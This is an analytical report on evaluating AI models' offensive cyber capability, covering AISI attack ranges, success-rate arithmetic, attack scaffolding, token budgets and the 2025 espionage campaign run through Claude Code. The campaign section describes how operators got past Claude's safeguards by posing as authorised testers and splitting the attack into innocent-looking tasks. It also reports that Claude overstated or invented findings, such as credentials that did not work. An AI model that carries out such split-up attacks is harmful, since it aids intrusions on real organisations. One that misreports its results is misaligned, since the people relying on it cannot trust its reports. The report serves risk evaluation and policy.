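The intruder at Harrow Freight spent eleven days on the attack without anyone interfering. A company that monitored its network would have had many chances to notice, because a failed exploit can crash a program and a failed login leaves a record. Staff who spot either one can disconnect the machine or change the passwords, so the intruder can't try again and perhaps loses everything gained so far.

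Let *d* be the probability that a failed attempt ends the attack. The model gets its retry only if the failure goes unnoticed, so its chance of getting past a step is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*p*.

The table gives the chance of completing 32 steps with at most one retry per step.

| Success rate per attempt | No failure ends the attack (*d* = 0) | Half of failures end it (*d* = 0.5) | Every failure ends it (*d* = 1) |
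|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 72% | 16% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 92% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 | Over 99% | 85% | 72% |

Monitoring most hinders an attacker like Mule, which depends on retries. It can also catch an attacker who makes no mistakes, since successful steps leave traces too. If each step carried a 2% chance of discovery, such an attacker would complete only 52% of 32-step attacks.

AISI knew early on that its tests lacked this pressure. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of capture-the-flag exercises and describes plans for ranges with defensive tools. AISI's best-known range has no such tools, so its results belong in the first column.

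### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's test of a 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has around 20 machines on four subnetworks, and the model starts without any passwords. Its goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and lists the skills they require, including reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

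The model starts out connected to the network, so a complete run covers most of an end-to-end operation but not the initial break-in from outside. AISI also included no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alerts.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had completed the range in 3 of 10 runs. No model had completed it before. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

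If all 32 steps were equally hard, completing 3 out of 10 runs would take a success rate of about 96.3% per step (the 32nd root of 0.3), and completing 6 out of 10 would take about 98.4%. So a gain of two percentage points per step would double the number of completed attacks. But ten runs is a small sample, so the true completion rate behind a result of 3 out of 10 could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and luck may explain part of the difference between the checkpoints.

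Both per-step rates include any retries the model made. If the first checkpoint had retried each failed step exactly once, its first attempts would have worked only 81% of the time, and it would have completed about one attack in 900 against a defender who stopped it at the first failure. Nobody knows how many retries it needed, but the example shows how much a result like this can depend on the absence of defenders. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

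AISI also counted how many steps each run completed, which provides a check on the assumption that the steps are equally hard. If the model's chance of success at each step, *p*, is 0.963, it should complete an average of *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³² steps, or about 18. AISI observed an average of 22. The three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 total steps, so the seven incomplete runs averaged nearly 18 steps each before failing, compared with about 12 under the formula.

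Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that test, shows a similar pattern. It averaged 16 steps. If all steps were equally hard, a model with that average should complete about two runs in ten, but Opus 4.6 completed none. With so few runs, either discrepancy could be chance, but both are what we would expect if most steps were easy for these models and a few were much harder.

For example, suppose that 29 of the steps each succeed 99.5% of the time and that three hard ones, the 14th, 22nd and 30th, each succeed 70% of the time. A model with those rates would complete 30% of its runs and average 22 steps, which matches both of Mythos Preview's April results, though other patterns would fit too. Making the 29 easy steps perfect would raise the completion rate to 34%. Raising the success rate on the three hard steps to 89% instead would raise it to 61%, about the same as the later checkpoint's.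 A skills test made up of tasks like the 29 easy steps would fail to measure nearly all of that improvement.

### What the separate tasks predicted

AISI's separate-task suite consists of 95 capture-the-flag exercises at four levels of difficulty. The expert level covers skills such as writing exploits for memory flaws, attacking cryptography and unpacking disguised malware. The Decoder reports these average scores at that level:

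| Model | Expert tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

AISI's own April post gave Mythos Preview 73%. The gap between the top two is within the margin of error, and GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher but did not complete more attacks. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs. AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10, the same as Mythos Preview's first result.

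This partly supports using component tests to predict which models can carry out a whole attack. The two models with clearly higher expert scores were also the first two to finish the range, and their completion rates were about as close as their scores.

That person could not have worked out the success rate. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the tasks at what AISI calls practitioner level, one level below expert. The formula would give a 72% chance of completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones if each were like a practitioner task, and about one chance in 48,000 if each were like an expert task. GPT-5.5 actually completed them all in 3 out of 10 attempts, and the scores don't show which level to use. The Last Ones presumably mixes easy and hard steps, and retries further complicate the estimate.

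Separate tasks also don't test whether a model can connect one step to the next. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security risks, reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, follow a plan with branches or fix problems they caused. At Harrow Freight, an intruder who crashed the login server while breaking in would have to recover from that before doing anything else. Capture-the-flag tasks don't test this kind of recovery because each one starts fresh. Irregular concludes that tests limited to individual tasks underestimate operational risk. But if such tests hide failures, they should make a model look more dangerous than it is, at least until it learns to link the steps. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* says that models can now do this, and cites a group of AI agents that kept up an intrusion for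 several days.

The skills suite is also almost too easy for the best models. AISI uses a set of separate tasks to track progress over time. Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of those six. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise found that capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation, the point at which leading models score too high for a test to distinguish them. Two models could both score 100% on such a test and still perform very differently on a 32-step attack.

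### A shorter attack that was harder

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, but neither GPT-5.5 nor the first version of Mythos Preview could complete it. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 runs.

That checkpoint's results on The Last Ones implied a success rate of 0.984 per step. At that rate, it should have completed a seven-step attack 89% of the time, but it managed only 30%, which implies about 0.84 per step. The rates probably differ because each range's designers decide what counts as a step. A step might be a single command on one range and an afternoon of reverse engineering on another. The exponent in the formula depends on those decisions, so we can learn little about how hard a "32-step attack" was from the step count alone.

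Cooling Tower also exposes a weakness in end-to-end tests, which can't measure a model's skill at steps it never reaches. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment, and The Decoder reports the same of GPT-5.5. AISI pointed out that this failure didn't necessarily mean Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial systems. A criminal group with someone who could handle the ordinary network might have found the model very useful for the rest. A test that starts at the industrial equipment would have been more informative about that danger.

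### A network with no planted route

The designers of both these ranges laid out a path for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range to date, has no such path. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network that had gone through threat modelling (working out how an attacker might approach it) and a security review of its design. AISI wanted to test whether a model could find a way through by itself and then use it.

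AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity authority, when designing its newer ranges. Experts spent five months building Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that AISI tested for comparison, failed every time.

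GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, and AISI put its median cost at $168. Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. For an attack as long as The Last Ones, that would mean a success rate above 99% per step. But Zero Energy has no official number of steps, because nobody planned the route.

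Such a large difference was hard to predict from the earlier model's component scores. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on separate network-attack tasks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Gaps of that size can compound over linked steps into very different completion rates, but no one could have used this to predict that Zero Energy would separate the two models. AISI already had months of results from separate tasks and easier ranges, yet it had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

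The test was easier than an attack on a real company would be. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with the released versions. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, but it still had no security team to respond when a model did something suspicious, so a failed attempt had little consequence. It is hard to say how much this helped the models. A five-hour attack could finish overnight before anyone read an alert, but a company that monitored its network around the clock might have stopped it in the first hour.

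The third condition was an accident. A mistake in setting up the range gave the models a foothold inside the network, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as a head start. This removed at least one step from the attack, and against a well-secured company that step might be among the hardest. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can find their own way through a hardened network once inside, but much weaker evidence that they could get in.

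Real intruders sometimes get a head start as well. RAND observed one AI model build on the progress another model had already made in a target system, which saved it time and money. An attacker with a stolen password or a bribed employee would also start past the first step. Still, for a company deciding whether its model can attack hardened targets, Zero Energy is much better evidence than The Last Ones, which has a planned route.

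### Where the work in an attack lies

Before models could finish ranges like these, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out which parts of an attack mattered most. They chose thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. They asked ten of Google's offensive security experts how many days of work each phase would take a typical Google specialist without AI, and what else it would cost. Any phase that took at least 10% of the total counted as a bottleneck.

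| Kill chain phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The shares are rough because they come from one or two experts' estimates for each attack, and a single case can change them a lot. Without SolarWinds, the 2020 espionage campaign that spread through a software supplier's updates, the share for actions on objectives falls from 18% to 11%.

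Even so, by these estimates, no single component skill could have met Google's old factor-of-ten rule in an average case. If a model made weaponization free, an average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. To cut the cost to a tenth, the model would have to make the five most expensive phases free.

However, an attack's total effort is the sum of the effort spent on each phase, while its chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each phase. Installation takes only 3% of the effort, so making it easier saves an attacker little work. But a model that fails at installation half the time and can't retry completes half as many attacks as it would if installation always worked. The DeepMind study identifies the phases where AI could save attackers the most work, which may not be the phases where an AI attacker is most likely to fail.

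Models' weak points have also changed since then. In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash did far better at avoiding detection and attribution than at exploiting vulnerabilities. It solved only 11 of 50 challenges overall, and Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. By late 2026, the order had reversed in Irregular's tests, where GPT-6 Astra solved every separate vulnerability task but only 52% of the evasion tasks. The tests differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Flynn and colleagues had warned in 2025 that evaluations often overlooked evasion and persistence. Ranges without defenders still can't show whether a model's evasion is good enough.

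### What a component score can establish

Suppose a model succeeds at each of an attack's 32 steps 90% of the time, but the evaluator doesn't know whether its failures tend to happen in the same runs. It could complete anywhere from none of its attacks, if every run contains at least one failure, to 90% of them, if the failures all fall in the same runs. At 99% per step, the range is only 68% to 99%, so very high scores on every step would be strong evidence that the model could complete the whole attack.

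Scores that high are hard to measure. To be reasonably confident that a model fails at a step less than 1% of the time, an evaluator would need about 300 attempts in a row without a failure, or 9,600 attempts for 32 steps. AISI's expert-level scores for recent models are averages over five runs. By comparison, 12 runs of Zero Energy at the median cost come to about $2,000 and measure the completion rate directly, although a range is expensive to build.

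Low scores can be more useful, because a model can't complete an attack more often than it gets past the hardest step it can't avoid. If the attack needs a new exploit and the model can never write one, the attack will fail unless a person or another model supplies the exploit. But this holds only for skills the attack needs. GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of AISI's expert tasks and still took over a whole simulated network, so an evaluator would have been wrong to treat those failures as proof of safety.

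## How far do scaffolding and tools turn separate skills into an attack?

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a network, it needs software, called scaffolding, that runs its commands, returns the results and keeps it working towards the goal. Scaffolding can determine whether an attack succeeds. In one 2025 comparison, the same model captured something valuable on 3 of 40 practice networks with ordinary tools and on 37 with a purpose-built toolkit. A model that fails an end-to-end test today could therefore pass next month without any change to the model itself.

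### What the surrounding software does

Suppose an AI model is attacking Harrow Freight. Without tools, it can suggest scanning the company's servers, but a person has to run the scan. Tools can also supply skills the model lacks. If the scaffolding includes a library of ready-made exploits, the model doesn't have to write one for Harrow's outdated login server.

The scaffolding also keeps a record of the attack, because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once and eleven days of command output would far exceed that limit. Some scaffolding keeps a database of the passwords and machines the attacker has gained, which the model can look up when needed. A simpler method, called compaction, replaces earlier text with the model's own summary.

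Large jobs are easier if several agents share them. One can plan while another studies the login server and a third searches files, so the details of one task don't crowd out the rest. The scaffolding can also check whether each command worked and try again if it didn't. Retries take only a few lines of code and can keep a failed command from ending a long attack.

Magpie, which loses track of its task after an hour, would gain most from the record. With good notes it might reach Harrow's database, and an end-to-end rule that had cleared it would then classify it as dangerous. Mule, which is persistent but unskilled, would gain most from the exploit library.

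### One model, forty networks

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic present a toolkit of the same name for attacks that cross many machines. They tested it on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, all with known flaws and no defenders. Each system had five attempts per network and succeeded if it captured at least one key machine or set of data in any attempt. The baseline was Claude Sonnet 4 with a command line and a prompt they wrote with an expert. No other existing system they tried outperformed this baseline.

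They first studied why models with only a command line failed. Depending on the model, 47% to 90% of what it tried was irrelevant to the attack, and it carried out another 6% to 41% incorrectly. Its memory also filled with clutter. In one run, 108 commands produced 54,000 tokens (words or parts of words), including long lists of file paths.

With Incalmo, the model gives broad instructions, such as to scan a network or move to a certain machine. Ordinary programs without AI turn these into commands and run them. Other programs record the information gathered so far and suggest routes to the target. Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered.

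| What the model had | Models | Networks where it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Command line and expert prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 |
| Full toolkit | Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 |
| Full toolkit | Ten models, tested separately | 6 to 9 of 10 |
| Toolkit without the broad instructions | The same ten | 0 of 10 |
| Toolkit without direct access to the record and route-finder | Several models | 1 to 5 fewer out of 10 |
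| Toolkit with AI agents running every command | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

Incalmo helped mostly by carrying out the steps of an attack for the model, though it also did some linking of skills the model already had. These models could plan an attack on a network long before they could reliably execute one. A developer that tested only component skills could have seen poor exploitation scores and concluded that the model was safe, even though an exploit library was enough to make up for the weakness.

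Incalmo's exploit library works only for known flaws, so it can't help with an attack that needs a zero-day. The 37 out of 40 result is also less general than it looks. When Anthropic summarised an earlier round of the work, it acknowledged that the researchers had designed some of the tools with their test scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new ones. In that round, which included models from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest, models with the toolkit fully compromised 5 of 10 networks and partly compromised 4 more.

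### What $36 of computing can add

An attacker can improve an agent without a research team. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) limited an imaginary attacker to eight hours on one high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36 to use. The attacker had no outside help and no stronger model to learn from. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a freely downloadable model, and was tested on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high school students.

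Wei and colleagues tried five kinds of improvement:

- making more attempts at each task
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow
- training the model further on 33 of its own successful runs

Only one of the methods for improving the agent changes the model's weights. The agent originally solved 58% of the tasks in a single attempt. The best method within the budget was rewriting the agent's instructions, which raised that to over 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%, without changing the weights.

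Part of the gain comes from comparing a baseline of one attempt with an improved figure that allows several. Allowing several attempts is fair for some targets. An attacker with a copy of Harrow's login software can crash it a hundred times at home, and needs only one exploit that works. But on Harrow's own network, a failed attempt can end the attack. Wei and colleagues treat such targets as allowing a single attempt, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computing.

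The cheapest improvements help most with skills that an attacker can practise offline, such as exploit development. They help less with moving through a target's network, which is harder to practise.

### Is the model dangerous, or the system?

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used a model small enough to run on a consumer laptop to search a 550-line program in which they had planted nine flaws. The system found all nine with its full scaffolding, but without the hand-built parts, the same model could not trigger any of them and identified the faulty line for only two.

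Conventional search patterns and prepared test inputs accounted for nearly all of the system's success. The researchers had also adjusted the system to these nine flaws over five versions, so its perfect score is weak evidence about how it would perform on other software. But the gap between the two set-ups shows how misleading a single score can be. Someone who credited the model with all nine discoveries might restrict it even though it was nearly useless on its own.

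Riegler and colleagues also point to research on stronger models, including work on AgentFlow, a system that searches automatically for better scaffolding. The AgentFlow paper compares publicly ranked scaffolds that all used the same model, and their success rates on 89 general computing tasks ranged from about 20% to 80%. AgentFlow's search, using a downloadable model, led to the discovery of ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, but it required 192 chips running for a week.

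They conclude that hacking ability belongs to the model, the scaffolding and the test procedure together. That seems right, but a company that writes a safety framework mostly controls the model, so it needs to know how much restricting that model would reduce the danger. It can find out by testing an already available model in the same scaffolding. With Incalmo, all ten models succeeded on most of the networks, so withdrawing one would have achieved little. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so the result there depended on the choice of model.

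The lack of an agreed comparison caused trouble in June 2026, when a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic believed the directive was a response to a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that had led a model to find software flaws. It objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government lifted the directive that month after testing the safeguards. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that gives a jailbreak a score of zero if a public tool in equivalent scaffolding gets an equivalent result without much more time or any extra expertise.

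Riegler and colleagues want people who build scaffolding to share responsibility for assessing it, at least when they report or rely on the results. European law doesn't clearly provide for this. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original, and adding scaffolding uses no training compute. Criminals would ignore a duty to assess scaffolding, so it would mainly improve the evidence that companies and governments act on.

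### How long the model is allowed to run

Evaluators also have to decide how many tokens a model may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, its 32-step range, on a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview 100 million. If it had stopped every run at 10 million, it would have recorded no complete attacks by any model.

AISI found that Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached even that limit, so its average of 22 steps was a lower bound on what it could do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers five models on the same range, including a later version of Mythos Preview. Three of the five were still improving at 100 million tokens. The later Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top, while the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so lower down, apparently because it had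 reached the limit of its ability.

A token limit affects whole operations more than separate skills. AISI found that models use more tokens on tasks that would take a human expert longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The effect is large even for separate skills. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14 hours.

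The extra running time is cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a danger threshold. It also found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, which would be about 5.4 in that example (25 points over 4.6 doublings).

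These gains depend on scaffolding too, because a model can't use 50 million tokens unless something manages its memory. AISI used compaction for this and says it can't precisely separate the scaffolding's contribution from the model's.

More running time can't make every model a strong one, however. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, finds that the gains eventually level off. Models trained with more computing power also scored higher at every running-time budget. To match a model trained with ten times as much computing power, a developer would need roughly 25 times as much computing power to run the smaller one. These results aren't specific to hacking, but they suggest that an attacker can't match a new model simply by running an old one for longer.

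### Do newer models still need custom tools?

Newer models have less need for specialized tools on the kind of network that Incalmo was built for. One such network imitates the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, gave up before finding the target machines when it had only standard tools. With Incalmo, it copied data from all 48 databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack with only standard tools in 2 of 5 attempts.

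In *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that barriers to using AI in fairly autonomous attacks were "rapidly coming down". But without Incalmo, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on 5 of the 9 networks in that test. The attackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 also built their own framework.

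By 2026, a general-purpose coding agent could do many separate hacking tasks. In an earlier RAND study, people with eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder capture-the-flag challenges. In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, without a specially built toolkit. Both the models and the scaffolding had improved, so we can't tell which contributed more.

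Scaffolding still matters, since Claude Code is itself scaffolding. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviews results from several hacking benchmarks. In every one, adding agent scaffolding improved a model's performance more than moving to the next generation of model did.

Custom scaffolding can still outperform general scaffolding. *ChainAgent* (2026) describes an agent that looks for flaws in web applications and works out how an attacker could combine them. Using the model DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it found 136 real flaws, while Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, found 58 with the same model. The gap was smaller with another model. ChainAgent had an even greater advantage in working out how to combine flaws, which Codex did poorly even with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. None of these models was among the best available by November 2026,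 so we can't tell from this comparison how much custom scaffolding would add to the best ones.

Custom tools seem to lose their value first on tasks that models have learned to do alone, while still helping on harder ones. Newer models also gain more from long runs. AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Developers may now be more likely to underestimate a new model by stopping the test too early than by leaving out custom tools, and any attacker with some money can let a model run for longer.

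### Three ways to allow for better scaffolding

A company could define the hazard as what a model can do with the best available tools. OpenAI comes close to this, since it commits to testing with the best scaffolding it has and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Amazon uses people to draw out more of its models' abilities. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes automated tests followed by red teams of experts who try to misuse the model in realistic conditions.

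This approach tests something close to what a capable attacker would have. But "best available" changes constantly, and a developer may not find the best scaffolding before somebody else does. AISI says that the simple scaffolding and low token limit it uses to track progress understate what models can do. The definition could also count too many models as dangerous. With Incalmo as the best tool, all ten models that Singer and colleagues tried might have qualified, including small ones. Comparing each model with an already available one in the same scaffolding would avoid that.

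A company could also add a safety margin to component scores. Suppose it considers a model dangerous if the model solves 80% of a set of tasks. To allow for the roughly 23-percentage-point improvement that Wei and colleagues achieved for $36, it would lower the threshold to 57%. But with Incalmo, the share of networks on which Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded rose by 85 points. A margin that large would put the threshold below zero, so every model would count as dangerous. The two figures come from different tests, but no single margin could sensibly cover both.

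Margins work better for token budgets than for tools, because performance changes more smoothly with budget. If each doubling of the budget adds 5.4 points, a company that expects attackers to use four times as many tokens as its testers can set a margin of about 11 points. It can't calculate a margin this way for a toolkit that nobody has invented yet.

The company could instead test the model again after release. Of the three approaches, only this one can account for scaffolding that didn't exist when the model came out. If the company tests every six months and a dangerous toolkit is equally likely to appear at any time, the danger would go unnoticed for three months on average. Testing whenever a notable new toolkit appears would shorten that delay. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one, which is another reason to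 test between releases.

For a model that runs on the company's own servers, retesting is a good complement to thorough testing before release, because the company can still add safeguards or restrict access. The company can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Riegler and colleagues therefore argue that developers should test thoroughly before they publish any weights, and should disclose the tools and budgets they used so that others know what they didn't try. Even a rough margin also makes most sense for these models, because they will remain available to anyone who later builds a better toolkit.

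## What did the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude show?

The best-known real attack that relied on custom scaffolding is a September 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Claude did most of the hands-on work, from reconnaissance to sorting the stolen data, but people chose the targets and approved the major steps. The campaign covered a whole attack, but it was not fully autonomous and needed no rare hacking skill. This evidence would therefore have been enough to classify the model as dangerous under some definitions but not others.

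Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified under oath at a congressional hearing in December 2025 that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said Anthropic based the attribution on the group's network infrastructure, its choice of targets and its working hours, with breaks for lunch and public holidays in China.

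### Who did what

The group built a framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework set several copies of Claude to work on it with hacking tools the group had connected. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting up | Very little | Chose the targets and started the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Gave general direction |
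| 3. Finding and testing flaws | Found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the move to exploitation |
| 4. Credentials and lateral movement | Collected passwords and other credentials, and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised their use on sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
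| 6. Documentation | Kept records that let operators resume an attack or hand it over | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic gives two examples of how long Claude and the human operator spent on parts of the campaign. Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on that stage.

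In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If each decision took 2 to 20 minutes, a campaign would need between eight minutes and two hours of a person's attention. An attacker who spends so little time per attempt can tolerate frequent failure. If the "handful" of successful intrusions means three to five, this attacker breached only 10% to 17% of its targets.

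The operator's last approval may have come after the theft. In the database example, Claude had created a hidden account and downloaded the results to a "local system" before the operator approved what to take. If that system belonged to the attackers, the operator was only deciding which stolen data to keep.

### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work", meaning the hands-on steps of the attacks. It has also described the figure as a share of "the campaign", of the campaign's tasks, and of the work that previously required humans. These quantities differ, and the choice between them matters because of the framework.

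Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and co-authored the study by Guru and colleagues, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and that people did it. Suppose people spent 200 hours building the framework, and the attacks then took the equivalent of 100 hours of work, of which Claude did 85. Claude's share would be 85% of the attacks but only 28% of the whole project (85 of 300 hours). If the group reused the framework for ten campaigns of that size, Claude's share of the total work would rise to 71% (850 of 1,200 hours).

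Claude's share of the work depends on how it is measured. Claude accounted for about 95% of the elapsed time in Anthropic's two examples, but it made none of the decisions about whether to go ahead.

Anthropic inferred the percentage from the speed of the activity, the number of requests and the pattern of use. Speed is weak evidence by itself, because an ordinary script can also carry out several operations a second. Anthropic's post first reported thousands of requests per second, but the next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second".

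A bigger problem is that Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. If an operator checked stolen passwords by hand or broke into a system without the model, Anthropic's records would not include that work. The human share could therefore have been well above 10 to 20%.

### An attack made of innocent-looking tasks

The operators got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the attack as authorised security testing and dividing it into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. An administrator at Harrow Freight might reasonably ask an AI model to list the machines on the network, check whether a password still works or summarise a customer database. Carried out together without Harrow's permission, those same tasks make up most of the work of breaking into its network and stealing its data.

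Graham testified that the group also spread the work across many accounts, with separate copies of Claude handling different parts. A company that judges each request separately could therefore see only component skills while an end-to-end operation was under way. To recognise the operation, it has to connect activity over time and across accounts.

This is a good argument for monitoring whole operations, but less clearly one for testing models on them, because a model can take part in an entire attack without any copy of it planning the whole attack. Anthropic's account is ambiguous about who planned this one. In one passage, Claude breaks the attack into tasks and assigns them to sub-agents. In the next, the framework's "orchestration logic" keeps track of the attack and moves it from phase to phase, while Claude carries out specific actions.

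The campaign is evidence that Claude could run most of an operation if the model itself linked the stages, but if conventional code linked them, it is evidence that Claude had adequate component skills inside good scaffolding. Guru and colleagues later supported the first reading, writing that the AI agent chained the stages together and made decisions in real time. But they too work for Anthropic, which has not published the framework's code or the logs that would settle the question.

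### Ordinary tools and invented results

The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. It did its own programming mostly to connect these tools to Claude. Claude wrote exploits tailored to the flaws it found, but Anthropic did not report any zero-days. Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

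GTG-1002 received the highest risk score in the study by Guru and colleagues, 100 out of 100. It used 30 ATT&CK techniques, and dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many. MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK, and most of the techniques listed in the entry are familiar, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and using stolen accounts. The entry draws on Anthropic's account, so it doesn't independently confirm what happened.

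A test for rare component skills would probably have missed what was unusual about this campaign. Claude acted more like Mule, the hypothetical model that is mediocre at everything but keeps going, than like Magpie, the brilliant exploit writer.

Unlike Mule, Claude needed checking. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as a critical discovery. These errors are worse than ordinary failures because a retry helps only if something detects the failure.

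Anthropic did not publish an error rate, but an example shows why the operators' reviews mattered. Suppose one in five of Claude's reported findings was false, and an attack depended on four findings in a row. Without checks, all four would be true only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and six would all be true only 26% of the time. An operator who caught the false findings at each review could send Claude back to try again. The approval points thus gave the group control over its targets and also made an unreliable model usable.

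### Which definitions would have counted it?

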